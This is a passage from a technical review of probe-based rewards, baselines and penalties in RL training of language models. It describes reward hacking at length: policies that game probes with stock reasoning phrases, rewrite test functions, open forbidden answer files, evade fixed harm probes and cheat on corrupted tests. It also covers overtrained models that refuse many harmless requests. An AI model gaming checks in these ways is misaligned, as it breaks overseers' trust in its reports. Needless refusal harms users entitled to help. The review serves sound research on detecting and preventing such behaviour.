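| Written verdicts from 8B model | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The probe on the 8B model agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed answers but trained the worst policy. (Xie and colleagues refitted the 1.7B probe on 500 labelled answers for the training run, so its macro-F1 there may differ slightly.) They suggest that the larger probes scored nearly every rollout close to the maximum, so the rewards GRPO compared barely differed. Standard GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If those rewards are 0.991, 0.993, 0.991 and 0.993, the advantages are still plus and minus one, so tiny errors in the probe determine the direction of the update.

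The 1.7B probe's lead over the written verdicts, 0.643 to 0.594, should be read with care because GPT-4o both trained the probe and graded the result. The policy trained with the probe may have learned GPT-4o's preferences along with better science. Members of the research team, judging blind, preferred its answer to the starting policy's in 72 of 100 cases. Training with the probe also raised accuracy from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions whose scoring doesn't depend on GPT-4o. Both of these results compare the probe-trained policy with the starting policy, not with the policy trained on written verdicts.

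The speed gain is easier to interpret. Judging took 2.3 hours with the probe and 25 hours with written verdicts. The whole run only went from 11.2 hours with written verdicts to 8.9 with the probe, because the judge works in parallel and the other training steps take the same time. The 500 labelled answers cost $2.43. A new subject may need new labels, because a probe trained on science rubrics reached a macro-F1 of 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine.

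### Steering a judge with a few examples

A developer with few labelled examples can steer the judge instead of fitting a probe. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) starts with up to 130 examples of correct preference judgements. It records the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) at the end of each example, then averages each head's outputs across examples. A search then selects the heads most useful for judging. To score a new response, the method sets the outputs of those heads to the stored averages, asks the model whether the response meets the criterion, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

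On RewardBench, where a judge chooses the better of two responses, steering with 130 examples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 72.0% to 77.2%. Fine-tuning the model on the same examples gave 73.6%, and steering with only 12 examples gave 76.1%. GPT-4o still scored much higher, at 87.6%.

The researchers also built a benchmark called PreferenceHack, in which the wrong answer has a superficial advantage, such as extra length. On the length pairs, unsteered Qwen chose the correct answer 1.4% of the time and GPT-4o 3.9%. Steering Qwen with 80 examples of this bias raised its accuracy to 78.4%. A second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, reached only 49.2% after steering, which is no better than guessing.

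*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* proposes the score as a reward for reinforcement learning but reports no training run that uses it. PreferenceHack can't substitute for such a run, because its biases are fixed in advance and the judge gets examples of each, while a policy in training can find a weakness that nobody has collected examples of.

### An accurate probe that failed as a reward

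Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) ran that kind of test in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, and the policy found such a weakness. Their paper is a student project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course. The reward experiments use one model with 0.5 billion parameters and one arithmetic task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. But the task has an exact checker, which makes it easy to see when the probe is wrong.

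In this version of Countdown, the model gets three or four numbers and must combine them to reach a target, using each number once. For example, to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, it can write 97 − 46 + 11. Yeung and Ramaswamy first trained the model with the checker as the reward. They then fitted a logistic probe to the activation at the end of the model's reasoning, to predict whether its answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.98.

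The probe worked very well for choosing among finished outputs. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 rollouts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the problems on which the probe was most confident, its accuracy was 98%.

They then continued training from the same checkpoint with the probe's score as the only reward.

| Step | Mean probe score | Accuracy according to the checker |
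|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

This is the 25-point loss that the paper reports. On held-out problems the drop was larger, from 55.0% to 23.6%, counting only the first answer in each rollout. A run that started from the model as it was before training with the checker fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

In the second probe run, the policy learned to produce text that looked like careful reasoning. Every rollout contained at least three of seven stock elements, such as "step by step", "therefore" or a numbered list, compared with 15% of rollouts from the model trained with the checker. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the policy gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. Correct solutions tended to contain these stock elements in the training data Yeung and Ramaswamy collected for the probe, so a probe could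 use them to predict correctness. The policy in the main run exploited the probe differently, by giving many answers in one rollout.

An AUROC of 0.98 describes how well the probe ranks rollouts that the old policy would normally write. Reinforcement learning changes which rollouts the policy writes, and it favours high scores whether or not the probe is right about them. Section 1 gave the closed form for the policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty, in which each rollout's probability grows by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. Yeung and Ramaswamy set $\beta$ to 0.001. If a wrong rollout scores 0.99 and a correct one scores 0.98, the ideal end point shifts the odds towards the wrong one by

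$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.99-0.98}{0.001}\right) = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000.$$

A hundred steps of training move the policy towards this end point, though nowhere near all the way. By contrast, choosing the best of 16 samples can't raise the probability of any output by more than a factor of 16, so a probe that makes a few rare mistakes can be excellent for selecting samples even if it would be terrible as a reward.

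Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to the policy's "gradient access" to the probe. The phrase is a little misleading, because the score was detached and no gradient reached the policy through it. The probe also read a frozen model, though they replaced that model with the latest checkpoint at every round. The exploit they describe appears in the generated text, so a probe on a model that was never replaced might also have failed to detect it. RLFR's use of a permanently frozen model can't be the whole reason it worked. RLFR also had far more labelled failures to learn from, a much larger model, and short continuations to grade instead of whole solutions. No experiment has separated the effects of these factors.

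They also claim that training changed the role of the probe's direction inside the model. Before the probe became the reward, steering along this direction affected accuracy no more than steering along random directions. Afterwards, at one of three steering strengths, accuracy was 25% with the probe's direction and 17% with a random one. The evidence is weak. The test used 97 partial solutions, and accuracy without steering was 24%, so most of the gap comes from the random direction lowering accuracy.

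### Keeping the checker in the reward

Where an exact checker exists, the simplest repair is to multiply its reward by the probe's score:

$$r = r_{\text{checker}} \times p_{\text{probe}}.$$

The Countdown checker gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong but readable one and 0 otherwise. The reward is this value multiplied by the probe score, so a wrong but readable answer with a probe score of 0.99 earns 0.099, while a correct one with a score of 0.9 earns 0.9. This doesn't always favor correct answers, because a correct answer with a score of 0.05 earns less than that wrong answer. The probe also influences which kind of correct answer the policy learns to produce.

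With this reward, accuracy did not collapse. The policy's first answer was correct 61.1% of the time, against 58.3% after training with the checker alone. The difference was not significant when Yeung and Ramaswamy counted one rollout per problem, so the product kept the probe from harming accuracy, but the probe did not clearly improve it. RLFR's reward is also a product, but its other factors measure legibility and relevance, so they can't reduce the reward for a fluent but false continuation.

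In another variant, the trainer samples eight rollouts, keeps the four with the highest probe scores and uses the checker's reward for those. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain, and the average number of answers per rollout fell from 1.83 to 0.91. That average means at least 9% of rollouts contained no answer, although Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the new style as committing early and getting it right.

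A checker can also limit which rollouts earn a reward computed from activations without a probe. *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards correct rollouts for having activations similar to one another's at a chosen position. An incorrect rollout can't earn this reward, even if its activations are similar to those of the correct ones.

### Probes as baselines

The safest way to use a probe in the training loop is as the baseline that the trainer subtracts from the reward. A short proof shows which baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged.

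With a baseline $b$, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The baseline does no harm if its part of this expression is zero. Suppose that $b$ depends on the prompt and not on the rollout. Then it has the same value for every $y$ and can move outside the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b(x)\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

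The output probabilities add up to 1, so raising some lowers others, and giving every output the same reward does not change the policy on average. For example, suppose a policy has two outputs and succeeds with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 0.3$. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p = 0.7$ for a success and $-p = -0.3$ for a failure, so the average is $0.3 \times 0.7 - 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0$. Multiplying both gradients by the same baseline keeps the average at zero, however inaccurate the baseline is.

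*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states the condition more generally: a baseline may use anything that is independent of the scored rollout once the prompt is fixed. The other rollouts in the group qualify because the trainer samples them separately. Yeung and Ramaswamy's design therefore averages the probe scores $v_j$ of the other rollouts,

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} v_j,$$

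and leaves out $v_i$. Including it would cause trouble. If the baseline for a rollout were its own probe score $v(y)$, the subtracted part would no longer vanish, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[v(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[v(y)].$$

The update would then maximise $r - v$, and the policy would be rewarded more for correct answers that the probe scores as wrong. Averaging over all $G$ scores, including $v_i$, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the objective becomes $r - v/G$. GRPO's group mean also includes the rollout's own reward, but this only multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$, before the division by the standard deviation.

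Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this baseline but did not run it, so its safety rests on the proof. The benefit would probably be small. Each $v_j$ is a prediction of $r_j$, and the checker has already supplied $r_j$. Even a perfect estimate of the policy's success rate wouldn't help much with large groups. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, subtracting the exact success rate gives the advantage a variance of $p(1-p)$, while subtracting the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards gives

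$$p(1-p)\left(1+\frac{1}{G-1}\right).$$

Knowing $p$ exactly would reduce this variance by an eighth for groups of eight and by half for groups of two. A good estimate of $p$ would mainly be useful for letting a trainer sample fewer rollouts per prompt.

PPO's separate baseline network, called a critic, provides such an estimate, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the critic's errors pass into the policy's updates. The proof above shows that these errors don't systematically push the updates in the wrong direction as long as the critic's prediction uses only the prompt, though they can still make the updates noisier. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* proposes estimating the value from the policy's internal states, which would avoid the second large network.

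### Value estimates inside the model

A low-compute critic of this kind is possible only if the activations predict success before the model has written its answer. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* gives some evidence that they do. The researchers trained small probes to estimate the value of a partial solution, meaning the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from there. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The probe's accuracy stayed roughly the same with fewer than 1% of the numbers in the activation left, and the researchers call the remaining ones "value neurons".

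The probe's predictions were modestly accurate when it used only the question. Its AUROC averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. By the end of a response, the probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but a baseline for the whole rollout can't use a reading taken that late.

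The researchers removed the value neurons by setting the top 1% to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, while removing random neurons changed it very little. They also tested factual recall in one layer, where accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one benchmark and fell by 3.0 on another. They treat these results as preliminary evidence that the neurons are related to reward, because the chosen neurons may also have unusually large activations, and removing such neurons could disrupt reasoning for other reasons.

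GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but value estimates for partial solutions could give different parts of the rollout different advantages. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the proof for baselines also works at each step. Let $s_t$ be the text so far. The estimate $V(s_t)$ doesn't depend on which token comes next, so subtracting it from the final reward when updating that token leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

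The other quantity studied in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* is the temporal-difference error, which is the change in estimated value from one step to the next:

$$\delta_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}).$$

(This leaves out a discount factor.) The researchers found a similarly small set of neurons that predict it and named them "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. They used these predictions to choose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step of a solution. Accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

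They did not use either set of neurons in training, where the two would carry different risks. $V(s_{t-1})$ is a safe baseline for the paragraph written at step $t$ because it is computed from the text before that paragraph. $V(s_t)$ is computed after the paragraph is written, so the paragraph can affect it. If a trainer used $\delta_t$ as the advantage, it would reward any paragraph that raises the probe's reading, including a confident one with wrong arithmetic.

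## Probe scores as a penalty on unwanted behaviour

When a task has a working checker, the trainer can keep the checker's reward and use a probe only to penalise unwanted behaviour. The policy can't get a high reward from the probe's score alone, because it still has to pass the checker. This makes training less prone to the collapse that Yeung and Ramaswamy saw when the probe's score was the only reward. But a penalty can be too small to change the policy's behaviour, and it doesn't discourage hacks that the probe misses.

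### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that, in the median example, a probe that detects reading the tests gives the hack a score of 0.9 and the other three rollouts 0.1 each, and the trainer subtracts these scores from the task rewards.

| Rollout | Task reward | Probe score | Penalised reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest success) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +1.70 |
| B (hack) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.24 |
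| C (honest failure) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.73 |
| D (honest failure) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.73 |

Without the penalty, A and B both had an advantage of +1. Now the update makes A more likely and B slightly less likely. It still discourages the two honest failures more than B, the hack, because B keeps a little of its reward.

With these scores, the hack falls below the group's mean only if the penalty strength $\lambda$ is above 0.83. At $\lambda = 0.5$ its advantage is +0.47, so training would still reinforce it, but more slowly.

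On a hard problem where the hack is the group's only success, the penalised rewards at $\lambda = 1$ are 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the hack's advantage is +1.73, the same as without a penalty. The penalty has no effect in such a group until $\lambda$ passes 1.25, when the hack's reward falls below that of an honest failure and its advantage flips to −1.73.

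### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested a penalty while training two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Both models could rewrite the function that runs the tests, though the prompt never suggested it. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3.

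Without a penalty, both models tried rewriting the tests from the first step, but their solutions failed the real checks they wrote. They went back to trying to solve the problems and rarely succeeded. After about step 25 they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always pass. Phi never did this when it trained on easier problems. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. Hacking took over because the models rarely earned reward honestly, which is also why a weak penalty doesn't work.

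For the penalty, they considered three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and evaluation awareness (knowing that something will check the output). They wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each concept, none of them about code. In one shortcut pair, the speaker is judged on how many support tickets they close. The speaker closes tickets without fixing anything in one sentence and fixes the underlying problem in the other. Each concept's direction is the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of sentence, computed over 60 of the pairs from the last token at layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model.

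All three directions sorted the remaining 20 pairs perfectly, so this test gave no reason to prefer one of them. The shortcut direction was preferable on rollouts from models that had learned to hack. Its score rose with the hacking rate and separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions for verbosity, formality and code style. The deception score rose a little during training, while the evaluation awareness score rose for Phi and hardly changed for Llama.

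Wu and Tang excluded probes trained on labelled hacks from their comparison because those probes need examples of the hack in advance. Their own method also depends partly on such examples. They derived the direction from general sentences, but they chose it after seeing which one tracked the hack, and they set the penalty's strength using the hack rates of trained models.

During training, the method projects each rollout's activations onto the shortcut direction to get a score $s_i$, and standardises it within the group:

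$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\max(\text{std}(s),\, 0.1)}.$$

Rollouts with below-average scores keep their full reward. For the others, Wu and Tang tried two penalties, both applied before GRPO computes the advantages:

$$\text{additive: } r_i' = r_i - \alpha z_i, \qquad \text{multiplicative: } r_i' = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big).$$

(According to their description, the activations come from the last token of the prompt. All rollouts in a group share the prompt, so that reading would be identical for all of them and the penalty would always be zero. The score presumably comes from the rollout's own tokens.)

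They call the multiplicative version a discount, but at the strength they used, $\alpha = 2$, it multiplies the reward by a negative number for any above-average score, because $\sigma(z_i)$ is then more than 0.5. Suppose half the group hacks successfully and $z$ is 1 for the hacks and −1 for everything else.

| Rollout | Task reward | Additive, $\alpha=2$ | Multiplicative, $\alpha=1$ | Multiplicative, $\alpha=2$ |
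|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hack | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| Honest failure that compiles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the last version gives the hack a lower reward than an honest failure. This fits the results of varying the penalty strength $\alpha$ for Phi. With the multiplicative penalty, the hack rate fell from 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ to 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$, and raising $\alpha$ further changed little.

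The additive penalty also weakens as hacking spreads, because each hack then stands out less from the group. If 80% of the rollouts hack, $z$ is only 0.5 for a hack, and its additive reward rises to 2.5. The multiplicative reward stays negative, at −0.86.

After training, Wu and Tang measured the hack rate with access to the test function and the solve rate without it.

| Intervention during training | Phi: hacks | Phi: solves | Llama: hacks | Llama: solves |
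|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed while sampling | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

In the second row, the trainer removed the positive part of the shortcut direction from the activations while the model generated its training rollouts. Wu and Tang conclude that a penalty suppresses hacking more robustly than this kind of steering, because the policy can learn to hack without using the blocked direction. The multiplicative results support this conclusion, but the additive penalty, which used the same shortcut score, did only slightly better than steering on hacking, and Phi solved fewer problems with it. Most of the gap between the multiplicative penalty and steering is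 therefore due to the form of the penalty.

The multiplicative penalty had a similar effect on two newer models, cutting the hack rate from 79.0% to 18.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% for Qwen3-8B. Even in a group without hacks, about half of the honest solutions have above-average shortcut scores, and at $\alpha = 2$ the penalty removes their whole reward. This apparently did little harm when Wu and Tang trained Phi without access to the tests, although it ought to slow learning. Phi solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it.

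### Peeking at a forbidden file

The penalty in Fel and colleagues' Countdown experiment nearly eliminated the hack. The policy is Qwen3.5-9B, and the hack is opening the forbidden file that holds the target number. A correct answer on attempt $n$ earns $0.8 + 0.2/n$, and a failure earns nothing. The penalty uses the group-standardised probe score $s_i$ described earlier:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_g s_i, \qquad \lambda_g = 0.4 \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{std}(r)}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

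Here $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the start of training. The second factor reduces the penalty when the task rewards in a group are nearly equal. Without it, small differences in the probe's readings would determine the update in those groups.

The formula can also be used to compare a successful peek with an honest failure. If every peeking rollout has the same probe reading and every other rollout has the same lower one, the penalty separates the two groups by $\lambda_g/\sqrt{h(1-h)}$, where $h$ is the share of rollouts that peek. Before training, the model peeked in about 15% of rollouts, which gives a gap of 1.12 at full strength. That is more than the highest possible task reward, so a successful peek ranks below an honest failure. At 50% the gap is only 0.8, and a peek that succeeds on the first attempt again ranks above an honest failure. Real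 probe readings are messier, but the calculation suggests that the penalty works best if it starts while the hack is still rare.

Without the concept penalty, a policy trained with ordinary GRPO peeked at the forbidden file in every rollout within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. A penalty based on a random direction had the same result, so adding noise to the reward isn't enough to prevent hacking. A third method removed every rollout that opened the file, then computed advantages from the rest. It prevented hacking with only one of three random seeds. It is unclear why hacking emerged with the other two, since no update directly rewarded a peek, but removing a rollout also doesn't discourage the behaviour in it.

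With the concept penalty, peeking nearly disappeared within about ten updates, and by the end of training the policy solved 96 to 98% of the problems honestly. This was true for a logistic probe fitted to the model's own tool calls and for a difference of means from synthetic programming examples, some honest and some hacks. It also made no difference to behaviour whether the probe read the policy's own activations, with the score attached or detached, or those of the separate 35-billion-parameter model. (Attaching the score made the original probe much less accurate on the trained policy.)

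The task was unusually easy to solve without peeking, which probably explains some of the gap between these results and Wu and Tang's. The prompt gives an interval that contains the target, and the target is always the lowest number in it. A policy that learns this pattern can earn the full reward without peeking, whereas no such pattern helps with a hard LeetCode problem.

Fel and colleagues then gave the trained policies 512 chess puzzles without first training them on chess. The prompt forbade opening a file that contained the best move.

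| Policy | Peeks | Solves honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Countdown, ordinary GRPO | 99% | 1% |
| Countdown, penalty from its own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Countdown, penalty from the separate model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

The habit clearly transfers in both directions. Part of the gain in honest solving comes from not peeking. Before training, the model solved 26 puzzles for every 70 attempts without a peek, so if it had stopped peeking and otherwise played the same, it would have solved about 37% honestly. The rest of the gain suggests that training on Countdown also made the policy better at working with files and tools, or at persisting. The chess environment has the same structure as Countdown, though, with one permitted route and one file that the prompt forbids, so transfer to a hack that looks different would be a much stronger result.

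The separate model's larger size could explain the better score of 71% just as well as freezing the reader could. Fel and colleagues nevertheless give the score as a reason to use a frozen reader in their next experiment.

### Harmful answers

The next experiment revisits *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026), which trained two models to stop giving harmful answers without a task reward or examples of refusals. One was Llama 3 8B after abliteration, a procedure that removes the direction responsible for refusing. The other was Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse reliably.

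Their method samples an answer, reads a probe at each token, and passes gradients through the probe into the activations. If $z_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$, with positive values indicating harm, the loss for that token is

$$\max(0,\; 1 + z_t).$$

The probe penalty reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower. A KL penalty on ordinary instructions keeps the rest of the model's behaviour close to the original. The training acts directly on the activations. It isn't strictly reinforcement learning, because it doesn't use a reward to make sampled answers more or less likely.

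If the probe stays fixed, the policy evades it. In Libon and colleagues' runs, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates how much an answer helps with a harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted towards the side the probe classifies as safe. When the researchers refitted the probe after every update, using the same labelled texts but the current model's activations, harmfulness fell and general ability stayed nearly the same.

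They repeated the method for honesty with Qwen3-14B, using MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with 16, and the answers stayed coherent.

At most 1% of the answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Many changed the subject, promised help without giving any, or broke down into garbled text. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The loss specifies which internal states to avoid, but not what a good answer would be.

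Fel and colleagues used the same two models and turned the score into a detached reward. Unlike in Countdown, the probe's score is the only reward, with no task reward added. Each token's penalty is a discounted sum of the harm scores from that token onwards, so the update discourages tokens that lead into harmful text. The concept direction is the difference of means between harmful and safe answers. They take it either from a frozen copy of the initial policy or from the current policy, in which case they refit it after each update.

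The results below come from prompts that were not used to choose the final checkpoints. The baseline is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, here chosen by a text judge.

| Training signal | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Safe prompts answered, Mistral | Safe prompts answered, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.72 | 91% | 89% |
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.52 | 91% | 90% |
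| Updated probe, attached | 0.21 | 0.30 | 91% | 86% |
| Difference of means, current policy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 72% | 73% |
| Difference of means, frozen reader | 0.01 | 0.03 | 67% | 81% |

The frozen direction reduced harmful answers much more than the updated probes did, but the trained models also refused more harmless requests. Fel and colleagues describe this as "a few more refusals", citing refusal rates of 14 to 20% on safe prompts, compared with 2 to 10% for the updated probe. Those figures come from the prompts they used to pick checkpoints. On the unseen prompts in the table, Mistral refused a third of the safe requests. Many developers would not accept that rate and would prefer a method that reduces harmful answers somewhat less.

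Libon and colleagues found that a frozen probe fails, while Fel and colleagues found that a frozen reader works very well, because they froze different things. Libon and colleagues fixed the probe's weights but applied them to a changing policy, and gradients could move the policy's activations across the probe's boundary. With Fel and colleagues' frozen reader, training can't move the activations that the probe scores. When Fel and colleagues tried a fixed probe with attached gradients, it also failed, leaving harmfulness at 0.53 to 0.62.

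Harmfulness was about the same whether the direction was read from the current policy or with a frozen reader. Using a difference of means instead of a probe seems to have mattered more. With the frozen reader, Fel and colleagues compared it with several probes in a test that forces the model to begin its answer with a few compliant words. Harmfulness was 0.04 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama with the difference of means, and between 0.31 and 0.44 with the probes.

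They also found that the penalty worked better with a short horizon. With a horizon of 1 to 10 tokens, the typical harmfulness score was between 0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for a horizon of 100. A long horizon spreads the penalty over the whole opening of an answer, including words that had nothing to do with the harm.

The comparison between the two methods is less controlled than it looks in the table. Each setting had one random seed. Fel and colleagues tuned the strength, number of samples and discount of their own reward, but only the strength of the updated-probe loss. They also trained on harmful prompts alone, while Libon and colleagues sampled harmful and harmless prompts equally. This difference might have affected how often the models refuse.

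Longer training exposed a problem with using the harm score as the whole reward. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, harmfulness with the frozen reader was still 0.01, but the answers to harmful prompts had become long moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases. Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts and Llama 58%. A policy can lower its harm score by saying nothing useful, and these runs had no task reward to prevent that. In Countdown, a policy that stopped trying to solve the problem would have lost its reward.

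### Steering a finished model instead

A developer could also leave training unchanged and intervene each time the finished model runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model than any of the policies above. The coding tasks come from ImpossibleBench, which corrupts the unit tests so that a model can pass only by cheating. The model had tools and up to 120 turns per task. It cheated on 27% of the corrupted tasks and solved 75% of the original ones.

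One of their methods, activation capping, changes an activation only when it goes too far along the hacking direction. If $v$ is that direction at unit length and $\tau$ is the limit, the rule for an activation $h$ is

$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; v^\top h - \tau)\, v.$$

In the earlier three-number example, the hack's activation was $(2.0, -1.0, 0.5)$ and the honest rollout's was $(0.2, 1.0, 0.5)$. A limit of 1 along the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ changes the hack's activation to $(1.0, -1.0, 0.5)$ and leaves the honest rollout's unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would have shifted both.

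Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without significantly changing the solve rate. Meek and colleagues got even better results by adding a vector optimised to make honest statements more likely and hacking statements less likely. With this vector added to its activations, the model never cheated and solved 82% of the original tasks. Vectors from the coding tasks also reduced reward hacking on written tasks outside programming, after the thresholds were adjusted on 91 examples.

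However, a prompt listing principles against reward hacking worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 2%. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to become less reliable in long contexts and report that adversarial prompts can undo much of the gain, so steering may still be useful as a second defence.

The prompt's success does not easily carry over to training. The Countdown prompt also forbade opening the answer file, but ordinary GRPO still produced a policy that opened it every time. An instruction that a finished model mostly follows can lose its effect when training rewards the model for ignoring it.

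No experiment has compared a reward penalty with steering a finished model on the same hack. The closest comparison is Libon and colleagues' test with Mistral, where all methods used the same pairs of harmful and harmless answers. Training against updated probes balanced safety and general ability better than two run-time steering methods at every dataset size. It beat DPO on smaller datasets, but DPO caught up at 5,000 pairs. The test used the attached loss, so it is stronger evidence for training on activations in general than for reward penalties.

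Steering is quicker to try than a reward penalty and easy to adjust or remove. It also keeps the probe out of training, so the policy can't learn to evade it. Meek and colleagues still had to record 103 attempts, which took about three hours each on an H200 GPU, but a reward penalty would have required a whole training run as well.

A penalty acts before the hack displaces the intended learning. Wu and Tang's unpenalised Phi solved 1.2% of LeetCode problems when it could no longer change the tests, compared with 12.0% for the model trained with the multiplicative penalty. Steering the unpenalised model away from shortcuts might stop it from hacking, but wouldn't give it the problem-solving practice it missed.

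Changes to the weights may also be harder to undo than a steering vector, which anyone running an open-weight model can leave out. When Libon and colleagues applied abliteration to their trained models, harmfulness changed by between −0.03 and +0.07, while the same procedure raised it from 0.09 to 0.76 in the standard Llama model. They tested only this one common attack, and they note that an attack designed for their method might succeed.

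### The hack has to be known

The policies in the reward-penalty experiments had between 3 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers knew the hack in advance and built the environment around it, so they could count how often the policy used it. A developer training a larger model on thousands of environments would not have such a count for every hack. Without one, a falling probe score could mean that hacking had stopped or that the policy had moved to a hack the probe misses.

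A direction for a broad concept should help with unfamiliar hacks. Two results are encouraging. Wu and Tang used sentences about support tickets to find a direction that detects rewritten unit tests, and synthetic programming examples were enough to stop peeking in Countdown. But someone still has to choose the concept. Deception sounds at least as relevant to rewriting tests as taking shortcuts does, and its direction passed the same validation test perfectly, yet it tracked the hacking poorly. Wu and Tang would have had little reason to prefer either direction if they hadn't already had a run go wrong.

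The choice of which concept to penalise also determines which behaviours remain allowed. In Countdown, Fel and colleagues count it as honest if the policy learns that the target is always the lowest number in the interval. A developer who wanted to teach arithmetic search might consider that a leak in the environment. The penalty on opening a forbidden file would not discourage this shortcut, and the task reward would reinforce it.

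## Penalising, screening and judging by text compared

A monitor can also be a language model that flags hacks by reading the finished rollout instead of activations. The trainer can then penalise the flagged rollouts or drop them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared these options in *Steering RL Training* and again in the larger 2026 study whose coding probes were discussed earlier.

### The December 2025 benchmark

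The policy, Qwen3-4B, answered medium and hard LeetCode problems without a chain of thought. Each prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the answer. If the policy defined its own `run_tests()`, that version replaced the real one. A rollout counted as a hack if it passed its own tests but failed the real ones.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. In every run without an intervention, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked in 79% of their answers to new problems, and in another 14% they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

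*Steering RL Training* tested a monitor with ground-truth labels for which rollouts were hacks, a logistic probe fitted to examples of hacks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a text judge. The penalty equalled the reward for a correct solution. Each combination of monitor and intervention had three runs.

With the ground-truth monitor, penalties kept hacking at about zero and screening kept it at 0.9%. Policies trained either way solved more problems than policies trained without the loophole. The probe penalty prevented hacking in all three runs, although the probe classified only 80% of training rollouts correctly. The judge was right about half the time but caught most hacks, so its errors must have been mainly false alarms. The judge penalty gave some protection against hacking but slowed learning a lot.

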